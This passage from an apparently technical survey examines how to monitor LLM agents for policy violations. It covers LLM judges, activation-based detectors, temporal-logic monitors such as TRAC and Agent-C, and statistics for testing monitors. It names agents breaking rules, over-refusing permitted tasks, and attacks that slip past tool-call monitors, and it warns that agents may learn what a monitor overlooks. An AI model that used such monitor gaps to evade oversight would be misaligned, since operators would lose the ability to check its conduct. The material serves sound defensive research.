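In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the committee of three recent models found only one of five violations in ClawsBench. It appeared to do better on τ³-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark, where it agreed with people on 27 of 30 runs. But violations were very common there. The committee flagged at least one in 274 of 327 runs, so a judge that flagged every run might have agreed with people on about 25 of the 30.

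The study also used the committee's labels to test programs that look for proof of violations in an agent's log. These programs are part of the study's insurance scheme, in which an agent's provider promises that the agent will follow certain rules and deposits money. Users receive a payout if a program can prove a violation. The programs detected 63.6% of the runs with violations. Most of those runs came from AgentDojo, where lists of permitted recipients caught nearly every attack. On τ³-bench and ClawsBench together, the programs detected 52 of 282 runs (18%). The rate rose to 59% after the researchers changed the software around the agents to record more structured data, such as the user's approval of each change.

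Because the committee misses some violations, a correct alarm can also be counted as false. With the added records, the programs flagged five ClawsBench runs that the committee had labeled compliant. People had reviewed two of these runs and found a violation in one, where the agent repeated the same request more often than the policy allowed. The reported false-alarm rate of about 7% may therefore be too high. The reported recall is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many violations the programs would have caught among those the committee missed.

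### Reading activations instead of answers

Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, do not ask a model for a verdict. They use its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. Their method assumes that compliant conversations produce similar activations and that violations stand out from them. It has four steps:

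1. GPT-4o writes 100 short examples for each category of policy, some compliant and some not.
2. A model processes the compliant examples, and the software records the activations at the end of each text.
3. The software subtracts the average and rescales the rest so that compliant examples vary equally in every direction. This is called whitening.
4. It measures how far a new conversation lies from the average and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold.

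The rescaling matters because activations vary more in some directions than in others. A difference of 3 units from the average is ordinary in a direction where compliant examples typically vary by 5, but suspicious in one where they vary by 0.5. If *x* is the vector of activations, μ the average of the compliant examples and *W* the whitening matrix, the score is the length of *W*(*x* − μ). The software keeps only the 15 directions in which compliant examples vary most. It uses a small labelled set to select the layer and the threshold, so the method needs some examples of violations.

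The researchers tested five models on DynaBench, a collection of mostly multi-turn conversations with written policies. They report F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 86.0%, and the others ranged from 66.8% to 78.4%. A GPT-4o mini judge reached 70.1%, and a detector other researchers had trained for this benchmark reached 73.1%.

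In these tests, a model other than the agent read the finished conversation and supplied the activations. The scores therefore reflect how that model represents the text rather than what the agent was computing when it broke the policy. An operator with access to the agent's own activations could use those instead, which would add 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per conversation, compared with 1.47 seconds for the GPT-4o mini judge.

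False alarms would be a problem where violations are rare. In the five largest categories of DynaBench, the detector wrongly flagged between 14% and 17% of compliant conversations. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, a recall of 92% and violations in 1% of conversations, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Rachmil and colleagues note that an operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which also lowers recall, but they did not test this systematically.

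The GPT-4o mini judge did better on real records of tool-using agents. On 25 τ-bench runs with violations and 25 without, it had the highest F1 when the detector used its default threshold. The detector ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.87, and its best possible threshold would have let it beat the judge. But finding that threshold requires labelled runs from the kind of agent the operator wants to monitor.

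## Using a language model to read events and logic to judge them

A judge that reads a whole record has to work out what happened at each step and keep track of the order. An institution can split this work between a language model and a formal monitor. After each event, the language model labels which facts hold, such as whether a message approved a refund. The monitor then uses these labels to check whether the order of events breaks the norm.

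The formula for N1 mentions two facts, *refund* and *approved*. Suppose the buyer's complaint at step 2 ends with "please approve a refund". A careless labeller might report this as an approval, although it is only a request and comes from the buyer.

| Step | What the log contains | Correct facts | Verdict on N1 | Facts with one mistake | Verdict on N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer accepts an invoice | None | Not yet decided | None | Not yet decided |
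| 2 | The buyer complains and asks for approval of a refund | None | Not yet decided | *approved* | Satisfied |
| 3 | The seller pays a refund of 620 | *refund* | Violated | *refund* | Satisfied |
| 4 | The supervisor writes "OK, go ahead" | *approved* | Violated | *approved* | Satisfied |

(Steps 5 and 6 contain neither fact.)

The monitor applies the formula correctly both times, but the wrong label at step 2 permanently clears the seller because "satisfied" is a final verdict. Conversely, if the supervisor had written "fine by me" before the payment and the labeller had overlooked it, the monitor would report a violation by an innocent seller.

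### The TRAC algorithm

Alamdari and colleagues call their version of this design TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It needs only an agent's inputs and outputs, so it also works on agents whose code and weights are secret. TRAC repeats five steps:

1. The agent receives an input and produces an output.
2. The labeller reads the history so far and returns the facts that hold now.
3. The monitor rewrites the formula by LTL progression.
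4. If the formula has changed, TRAC adds an entry to a list called the witness. The entry contains the step number, the input, the output, the facts and the remaining formula.
5. TRAC reports its verdict and the witness.

With correct labels, the witness for N1 has one entry, the payment at step 3. The witness for N2 has four, from the accepted invoice to the missed deadline. A seller or buyer who disputes a verdict can check these entries without reading the whole log. Someone reading the witness could also spot the labelling mistake in the example, because the entry for step 2 would show the buyer's message next to *approved*. But few institutions review cases that their monitor has cleared.

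Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeller reports every relevant fact and never a false one. Every verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is then correct, and no continuation of the run can overturn it. The theorem gives no guarantee for a labeller that is right 99% of the time.

### TRAC against language-model judges

The researchers compared TRAC with judges in three simulated environments. In the first, a truck delivers 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. The second is a text-based cooking game with four rules, one of which requires the agent to examine an item right after taking it. In the third, an agent measures temperatures in a simulated science lab under five rules. Several language models acted as the agents. They were given the rules but sometimes broke them.

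There were four ways of auditing the resulting logs:

- A zero-shot judge received the log and the rules in plain English.
- A few-shot judge also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
- A third judge received the examples and a perfect list of the facts that held at each step.
- TRAC used a language model as its labeller.

The models ranged from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Over 40 runs, TRAC had the highest F1 score in all three environments, though the paper shows the scores only in a chart, without exact values. According to Alamdari and colleagues, TRAC with a small labeller matched or beat the largest models used as judges.

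Giving the third judge perfect facts did not reliably improve its F1 score, so the judges' main problem was probably following the order of events rather than recognising them.

The labellers judged 98% to 99% of facts correctly in the science lab and 87% to 99% in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in the truck environment. All six labellers in that comparison did about equally badly with the trucks, despite their different sizes, which suggests a common cause. The prompt asked about one action at a time, but some facts, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on earlier actions, so even a larger model would lack the information it needed.

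Accuracy also overstates how well a labeller performs, because most facts are false at most steps. Only 4 of the 24 labels for N1 and N2 in the marketplace example are "true", so a labeller that always answered "false" would be 83% accurate, but a monitor using it would never detect a violation of either norm.

### Where judges lose track

Alamdari and colleagues studied the judges' reasoning separately by writing artificial logs in which the facts were obvious. A typical step is "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The judges had to say whether each log met a rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

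The simple rule requires one event to occur and another to follow at any later step. The complex rule allows 16 sequences of events, all ending with the same event.

| What the researchers increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the events, from 1 to 1,000 | Smaller models declined from about 10 steps and ended close to guessing, while the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also declined |
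| Rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | The strongest models also declined |
| Objects described at each step | Smaller models declined, while the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also declined |

More precise wording did not reliably help, and neither did adding the LTL formula to the prompt.

These tests put the judges at some disadvantage. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and the judges could not use tools, although a current model could write a short program to check the order of events. In the first test, the logs also became longer as the gap between the events grew, so a judge may have failed because it had more text to read, not because the events were further apart. The distinction matters little to an operator with long logs, since the gap and the log length usually grow together.

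### The monitor as its own answer key

The comparison in the three environments has a more serious weakness. The answer key for which actions were violations came from TRAC itself, running with perfect labels, rather than from people. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy TRAC loses through labelling errors and how closely the judges match TRAC. It cannot reveal a mistake in the formulas or the monitor.

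The answer key may contain such mistakes. It uses a version of TRAC that restarts the whole formula after every final verdict, which can erase duties that are still pending, as a complete restart of N2 would. If an agent in the cooking game takes a knife, an apple and a pot at steps 1, 2 and 3 without examining them, TRAC reports the violation at step 2 but misses the one at step 3. The answer key would then count a judge's correct flag at step 3 as a false alarm. It is unknown how often this happened in the 40 runs.

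The restart would cause false alarms with N1. If the supervisor approved a refund at step 2, the formula would be satisfied and restart, so a payment at step 3 would look unapproved.

The choice of rules also favours TRAC. Every rule in the experiments can be translated into LTL, and none depends on taste or tone, unlike the paper's example of a warm greeting. The results support using a monitor for rules about order and timing, but they provide little evidence about other rules.

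### How label errors add up

Suppose a labeller checks three facts at each of 30 steps and has a 1% chance of getting each label wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 90 labels are correct is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%.

Many mistakes leave the verdict unchanged, however. N1 uses two facts, which gives 12 labels in the six-step example. Only four of the 12 possible mistakes would clear the seller on their own: a false *approved* at step 1, 2 or 3, or a missed *refund* at step 3. Labels after step 3 don't matter because the verdict is already final. The chance that all four labels are right is 0.99⁴, so the monitor reaches the correct verdict at least 96% of the time.

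A wrong verdict is more likely in a longer run. If the seller paid the refund at step 30 without approval, a false *approved* at any of the 30 steps could hide the violation. The model must also label the payment correctly, so 31 labels matter, and the chance that all of them are right is 73%.

Mistakes can also create false violations. In a run of 30 steps with no refunds or approvals, the monitor reports a violation if the labeller falsely detects a refund before it falsely detects an approval. At an error rate of 1% for each fact, this happens in about 23% of runs. If real violations are rare, most of the monitor's alarms would be false.

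Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A labeller that reads "please approve" as an approval will probably do so whenever a buyer uses those words. Repeated errors like this are easier to find and fix, but they affect every similar case until someone fixes them.

The simplest precaution is to use the language model only for facts that require reading. A payment tool's log already contains the amount, so ordinary software can decide whether a refund exceeds 500. The framework in *AgentLTL* (2026) checks agents' tool calls against temporal rules and gives each run a compliance score without a judge. Training a model with this score improved both its compliance and the correctness of its answers on workflows it had not trained on.

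### Acting on a predicted violation

A further version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. It has the agent's model generate several possible continuations of the next three steps and counts how many contain a violation. If the share is too high, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five possible actions and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder of the threatened rule to the agent's prompt.
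- It lets a copy of the model choose the action, with a prompt that contains only the rules and not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues tested each method in 40 runs per environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced violations, and the agents completed their tasks about as well as before. But the best method varied, so an operator would have to test all three on their own agent. Generating the continuations also adds computing time to every step.

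### Letting the model translate the rules

A language model can instead translate the rule text into logic before the agent starts, and a monitor then applies the result to the log, as in VIGIL. A translation mistake affects every case the rule covers, rather than particular events as a labelling mistake does. Translations are easier to review, though, because a person can check one formula before the marketplace opens, and nobody can check every label.

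Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that checks tool calls against formal rules. In its language, N1 could read:

Before(pay_refund(id = r, amount = a), a > 500, approve_refund(id = s), r == s)

In Agent-C, a rule can require that a refund above 500 have an earlier approval with the same refund number. If the record of calls lacks a fact that a rule needs, the rule can look it up in a database. Whenever the agent proposes a call, a solver checks whether the run could still comply with the rules after that call. If it could not, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can discard just the rejected call and continue from the text before it, which saves computation.

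The researchers tested Agent-C on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. With Agent-C, every run complied with the rules.

| Model | Tasks | Compliant runs without Agent-C | Tasks completed in compliance, without Agent-C | Tasks completed in compliance, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
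| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shop | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

In 17 further shop tasks, a simulated customer tried to make the agent break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

Agent-C's perfect compliance mainly confirms that the software works, because Agent-C comes with a proof that it never allows a call that breaks the formal rules. The result does not show that those rules match the written policy. The gains in completed tasks are partly due to the scoring, which did not count a run that broke the policy as a success even if the customer got what they asked for.

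Agent-C still depends on a labeller in some cases. The policies require the customer's consent before certain changes, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool the agent uses to record that consent. If the agent mistakes a question for consent, it can record it and make a change the customer never agreed to.

People wrote the rules for these tests, but in a separate experiment Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them from the policy text. It tended to add checks that the rules for other tools already covered. With these rules, Qwen3-8B complied in every shop run and completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same as with the hand-written rules. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model on one set of tasks with honest customers. Equal totals also do not prove that the two sets of rules allow and block the same calls.

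### Contracts that people review

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use a language model to draft a temporal formula with placeholders. Software replaces the placeholders with tests from a fixed list, such as "the agent called this tool" or "the amount is at most 500". The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. The monitoring itself does not use a language model.

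Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that the approval system supplies valid data, and the guarantee that the agent pays no refund above the authorised limit. If the approval system sends invalid data, the monitor can report a fault in the environment rather than a violation by the agent.

SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, tests whether agents complete permitted tasks and refuse forbidden ones. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and received 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

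| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the contracts did, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. Agents that had to follow a procedure from a prompt completed 87% of permitted tasks when it had one or two rules, but only 18% when it had ten or more, mostly because they refused too often. With contracts, the completion rate never fell below 77%.

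The contracts did less well in a second test, detecting 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe records from 23 models. When Xiao and colleagues corrected the most important label, which records whether the forbidden action had succeeded, recall rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that the contracts missed the rest because no rule covered those cases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall on the records was only 54.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test, and Xiao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

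On R-Judge, the contracts detected 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of their alarms were correct. The temporal rules of Kekatos and colleagues detected far fewer unsafe records, but those rules were general, whereas Xiao and colleagues derived their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks. The contracts' results may therefore not carry over to risks that the list omits. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software the system builds on.

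All of these results use contracts that people had inspected. Xiao and colleagues leave to future work whether a model can translate policies correctly without review.

### How translations go wrong

A translation needs two properties, which *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the text has a formal rule. Faithfulness means that the text justifies every formal rule.

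Software can easily check whether a formula is grammatical, but a grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) therefore counts a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the formula the user intended.

One such error is to reverse an if-then statement. Several models did this with the same requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), although they translated most of the others well. Reversing N2 gives:

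G ((X paid ∨ X X paid ∨ X X X paid) → accepted)

This formula requires the buyer to accept an invoice at each of the three steps before a payment. In the marketplace example, the monitor would report a violation at step 6, when the buyer pays. If the buyer never paid, the monitor would report no violation.

Ambiguous sentences are harder still to translate. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tested translations of requirements about what groups of agents can achieve. Accuracy was 85% to 88% for sentences with one meaning and dropped sharply for sentences with several. The models often returned a single formula when the sentence needed two. N3 has two readings, and the marketplace should choose between them, but a model might translate only one without flagging the other.

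A common safeguard is to translate each formula back into English and compare the translation with the original text. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* hides the original text from the model that does this translation, so that the model cannot copy it.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this kind of check on rules about who may use which data. The check found 26 of the 31 errors that remained after translation. In the five it missed, the translation had dropped a condition or named the wrong object but otherwise stayed close to the original wording. For N1, such an error might produce the rule "a seller must not pay a refund before a supervisor approves it". This sounds right, but without "above 500" the monitor would flag every small refund paid without approval.

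Checking formulas one by one also cannot reveal a rule that the model left out. To find omissions, someone has to go through the policy clause by clause and look for the matching formula. The pipeline in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* makes this easier by first splitting the policy into numbered requirements.

### Norms that still need a judge

Logic adds little to N3. If the norm only requires any reply to be courteous, the labeller effectively decides whether the norm was violated, and each of its mistakes about a reply produces a wrong verdict. Logic would become useful if the marketplace added a deadline, such as requiring a courteous reply within three steps. The monitor could then count the steps while the labeller assessed the tone.

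Monitors of tool calls have a similar limit. On AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks that Xiao and colleagues' system failed to stop involved no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks distracted the agent from its task, and others worked through the text of its reply. They accept that harmful text needs a separate check.

Some norms are also hard to break into steps. Suppose a rule forbids sellers to pressure buyers, and a seller sends ten polite messages that each mention how few items are left. Each message may not count as pressure on its own, and a formula that counts such messages would also flag a seller who was answering the buyer's questions about stock. A person or a language model has to read the whole conversation to decide whether the seller broke the rule, and long records are hard to judge.

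## Testing a monitor before relying on it

A monitor's error rates on household stories or airline bookings reveal little about how it will do in a marketplace, where the norms, the agents and the frequency of violations all differ. The marketplace should therefore test the monitor on its own records, in six steps:

1. Decide exactly what counts as a violation of each norm.
2. Draw a sample of cases that contains enough violations.
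3. Have people label the sample without seeing the monitor's verdicts.
4. Run the monitor and compare it with trivial alternatives, such as never reporting a violation.
5. Calculate recall and the false-alarm rate for each norm.
6. Repeat the test when the norms, the agents or the monitor change.

The procedure only compares verdicts with labels, so it works for rules, language models and combinations of the two. For a combined monitor, people should also label the facts in some cases, such as whether a message approved a refund. The operator can then tell whether a mistake came from the language model's labels or from the formula.

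### Deciding what counts as a violation

Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the 2,160 customer-service episodes. For each one, they judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether its decision to change the database or leave it alone was right. These judgments can differ. For example, an agent can follow the policy but change the wrong item.

The two annotators at first agreed about policy compliance in only 65% of episodes. As planned, they met once to align their criteria. They decided to judge compliance by the situation at the end of the conversation, so an agent that had corrected its own mistake would count as compliant. Each then independently relabelled all 120 episodes for policy compliance.

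That criterion would be wrong for N1. By the end of the six-event run, the seller has paid the refund and the supervisor has approved it, so the final state looks lawful even though the payment came first. A test labelled this way would count a correct alarm as false.

Narrower questions may be easier to agree on. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a model's response was an instance of one particular violation. Agreement between pairs of annotators had a kappa of 0.76, and agreement between the annotators and a language-model judge had a kappa of 0.71.

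### Finding enough violations

If 1% of cases are violations, a random sample of 100 contains one on average. The operator can avoid labelling thousands of cases by sampling more heavily where violations are likely and weighting the results. Im grouped the episodes by domain, by the safeguards in use and by how the automatic evaluators had disagreed, then weighted each sampled episode by the number of episodes it represented.

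Labelling only flagged cases measures a monitor's precision but not its recall, so the operator also needs to label some unflagged cases. Suppose a monitor flags 445 of 10,000 cases, of which 49 are real violations, and misses another 51. A random sample of 500 unflagged cases would contain about three of the missed violations, and each would represent about 19 unflagged cases. If the sample contains three, the estimated recall is 46%, but if it contains only one, the estimate is 72%. The operator can get a steadier estimate by using other evidence, such as buyers' complaints or a second monitor's alarms, to find a group of unflagged cases in which violations are more common.

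Testers can also plant violations, as Yang and colleagues did for CompliBench. This gives them as many violations as the test needs, but the measured recall applies only to the kinds they thought to plant.

### Labelling without the monitor's verdicts

Im's annotators received the policy, the customer's situation, the full conversation, and the tool calls that changed data. They did not see the evaluators' verdicts, the benchmark's correct answers, or the name of the agent's model. An audit found that the software had cut off long tool results in the annotators' files, and Im fixed this before labelling began.

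Labellers may need access to more information than the monitor has. If neither the marketplace's monitor nor the labellers can read approvals, both will misclassify the same refunds and the test will not reveal the problem.

Hiding the monitor's verdicts from labellers matters because people tend to adopt them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to assign themes to 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines. GPT-4's answers had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions, and the same answers scored 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions did not save the workers time. Trained staff may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, and themes leave more room for interpretation than a rule about refunds, but the effect is large enough to justify blind labelling.

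The wording of the question put to labellers also matters. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for four settings, including a dress code and a school meal policy. Some participants judged directly whether an item broke the rule. Others answered only factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers applied the rule to their answers. Each setting had 2,000 items, and twenty people from each group labelled each item.

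The factual answers produced more violations in every setting. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Telling people the purpose of the factual questions did not remove the difference. A combined monitor also labels facts and then applies a rule, so it may report violations that people would excuse. Labellers should therefore judge directly whether the norm was violated, and answer any factual questions separately.

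### When the labellers disagree

Im's published statistics imply these counts for the second round of policy labels:

| | Stricter annotator: violation | Stricter annotator: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient annotator: violation | 13 | 7 |
| More lenient annotator: compliant | 24 | 76 |

The annotators now agreed on 74% of episodes, up from 65%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both had labeled more episodes compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

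The low kappa is a better guide for testing a monitor than the raw agreement, because most of the agreement was on compliant episodes. The two annotators agreed on only 13 of the 44 episodes that at least one of them considered a violation. If the more lenient annotator were a monitor and the stricter one supplied the correct answers, the monitor's recall would be 35%, even though both had read the same policy.

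The annotators then settled their remaining disagreements in a meeting. The final labels contain 37 policy violations, and 24 of these were episodes on which the two had disagreed. A monitor's recall against the final labels therefore depends heavily on what the annotators decided in that meeting. Im kept the original labels and repeated the comparison using only those on which the annotators had agreed independently. This changed the order of the evaluators on policy compliance, so Im does not rank them on that measure.

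Disagreements between labellers are worth resolving when one of them has missed a message, or when the norm has a gap that the institution has the authority to close, such as whether an approval by chat counts. But labellers who know all the facts and accept the same wording may still disagree about whether a curt reply is discourteous. Recording a single answer would then hide their disagreement about how N3 applies.

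A majority vote hides disagreement among labellers. If 40% of people would find a reply discourteous, three random labellers will call it a violation by majority about 35% of the time, so the "correct" answer depends on who happened to label it. It is better to ask more people and record the share who see a violation.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to test a judge when several answers are reasonable. One method is to let labellers select every answer they consider reasonable instead of making them choose one. Suppose two labellers both think that a reply could count as courteous or discourteous. If they have to choose, one may answer "violated" and the other "complied with", so they appear to disagree although they hold the same view.

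An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reports a test in which five commercial models rated comments for toxicity. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for multiple reasonable answers.

The institution still needs a cutoff if it wants yes-or-no verdicts. It might count a reply as a violation when at least half of the labellers do, or only when 90% do. Guerdan and colleagues call this cutoff "a policy determination", and the institution cannot derive it from statistics. The operator should report the monitor's results on clear and disputed cases separately, because errors on clear cases are the monitor's mistakes, while many errors on disputed cases result from the choice of cutoff.

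### Trivial baselines and rare violations

ChatGPT-4 had a recall of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 4% on the household stories. If 1% of cases are violations, a monitor with these rates is right 95.5% of the time, while one that never reports a violation is right 99% of the time.

Youden's J is a monitor's recall minus its false-alarm rate. It is 0 for a monitor that flags cases at random, because the two rates are then equal, and 1 for a perfect monitor. Here it is 0.45, so the monitor does better than chance. The operator should also try a simple rule or a list of keywords, because a language model that does no better than these is not worth its cost.

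With a base rate *b*, a recall *R* and a false-alarm rate *F*, the formula for precision is:

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

The table applies this formula to 10,000 cases, using the same recall and false-alarm rate throughout.

| Base rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% (the household stories) | 1,005 | 318 | 76% |
| 5% | 245 | 380 | 39% |
| 1% | 49 | 396 | 11% |
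| 0.1% | 5 | 400 | 1% |

At a base rate of 1%, raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 20%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would lift it to 50%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the usefulness of programs that detect computer break-ins also depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. The calculation here assumes that recall stays the same when violations become rarer, which may be optimistic if the remaining offenders are the careful ones.

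The same rates can be used to estimate how common violations are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that, for violations, takes this form:

*b* = (share of cases flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

If the monitor flags 4.45% of cases, the estimated violation rate is (4.45% − 4%) / (49% − 4%), or 1%. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 4.4% rather than 4%, the estimate falls to 0.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, Youden's J, is small.

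### How much a small sample can show

Reporting results separately for each norm reveals weaknesses that a total would hide, but each result then rests on few violations. In Im's study, two of the evaluators caught all 11 forbidden changes to the database. A monitor with a true recall of 71.5% would still catch all 11 about 2.5% of the time (0.715¹¹), so the 95% interval for each evaluator's recall runs from about 72% to 100%.

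| Violations caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1% to 72% |
| 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 88% to 100% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% to 100% |

The first row matches the result in ClawsBench, where the committee of three models found one of five violations. If 1% of cases are violations, an operator would need a random sample of about 7,200 cases to get the 72 violations in the last row.

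These intervals use the exact binomial distribution. A common shortcut takes the observed recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but for 11 of 11 this gives an interval from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested such methods on simulated data and found that the shortcut failed on small samples, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals remained reliable. Wilson's method gives a lower bound of 74% for 11 of 11.

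These intervals all assume that the cases are independent. Im's episodes were not, because many repeated the same task, so Im calculated the intervals for the main results by resampling whole tasks instead of single episodes. A marketplace should likewise keep repeated refunds by one seller together when resampling, since a monitor that misses the first may well miss the others.

### Setting a threshold from costs

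Many monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. Let *M* be the cost of missing a violation and *A* the cost of a false accusation, both compared with the correct decision. If *p* is the probability that a case is a violation, flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, and leaving it costs *pM*. The operator should flag the case when *p* is greater than:

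*A* / (*A* + *M*)

Suppose missing a violation costs 600. If an alarm only leads a supervisor to check the refund, a false alarm costs 30, and the probability threshold for raising one is 30/630, or about 5%. If an alarm suspends the seller automatically, a false alarm might cost 5,400, and the threshold is 5,400/6,000, or 90%.

The formula needs a real probability, and a judge's score of 0.9 may not mean that 90% of such cases are violations. The operator can check this against the labels after weighting the sample to match the real base rate. A simpler method is to try several settings and add up the costs of each. The table compares the monitor from the previous calculations with an invented stricter setting with a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It assumes 10,000 cases, 100 of them violations.

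| Setting | Total cost if alarms lead to a check | Total cost if alarms suspend the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 49%, false alarms 4% | 42,480 | 2,169,000 |
| Recall 30%, false alarms 0.5% | 43,485 | 309,300 |
| Never raise an alarm | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Either setting is worthwhile if a supervisor checks the alarms, but the marketplace would do better without the monitor if suspensions are automatic. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma in detecting hackers, who are rare among users. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

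The hardest part of choosing a threshold is estimating the harm done by a false accusation, because much of it falls on the accused. An operator who counts only the supervisor's time will set the threshold too low.

### Repeated calls and shared mistakes

Asking a language model several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors but makes a consistent bias worse, because voting strengthens whichever answer the model tends to give. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports random errors in judges whose ratings changed between runs. If a model misses a particular violation 30% of the time, a majority of five calls misses it only 16% of the time. But if the model misses it 80% of the time, the majority misses it 94% of the time.

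Using several different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they make some of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, *n* judges with correlation *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so these ten are equivalent to 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Errors were more correlated among the accurate frontier judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

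A different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated too. Disputed labels could partly explain the shared errors in both kinds of judge, because every judge that reads a case differently from the labellers will appear to make the same mistake.

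Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors the models share and to choose a voting method before applying it to new cases. Blind human labels can serve as the trusted examples. A rule-based monitor always gives the same verdict on the same case, so running it again adds no information, but it may catch violations that all the language models miss.

### Testing again after a change

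How much of the test an operator has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the operator can reuse | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or rule in the monitor | The records and labels | Run the monitor on them again |
| A reworded norm | The records | Label them again and rerun the monitor |
| New agents, or new tools for the agents | The procedure | Collect and label new records |

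Reusing error rates measured on old agents for new ones is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this assumes the judge makes the same errors on both sets of agents' output. That assumption could fail if the new agents describe their work more confidently, since Advani found that confident phrases raised judges' scores.

An operator who adjusts a prompt until it does well on the labelled cases can no longer use those cases to estimate the monitor's error rates. The operator should therefore set aside part of the sample until the monitor is ready. After launch, the operator should keep labelling a few random cases, including some that the monitor has cleared, because agents may learn what it overlooks. The number of alarms would then fall even as violations rose.

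## Deciding what a detected violation calls for

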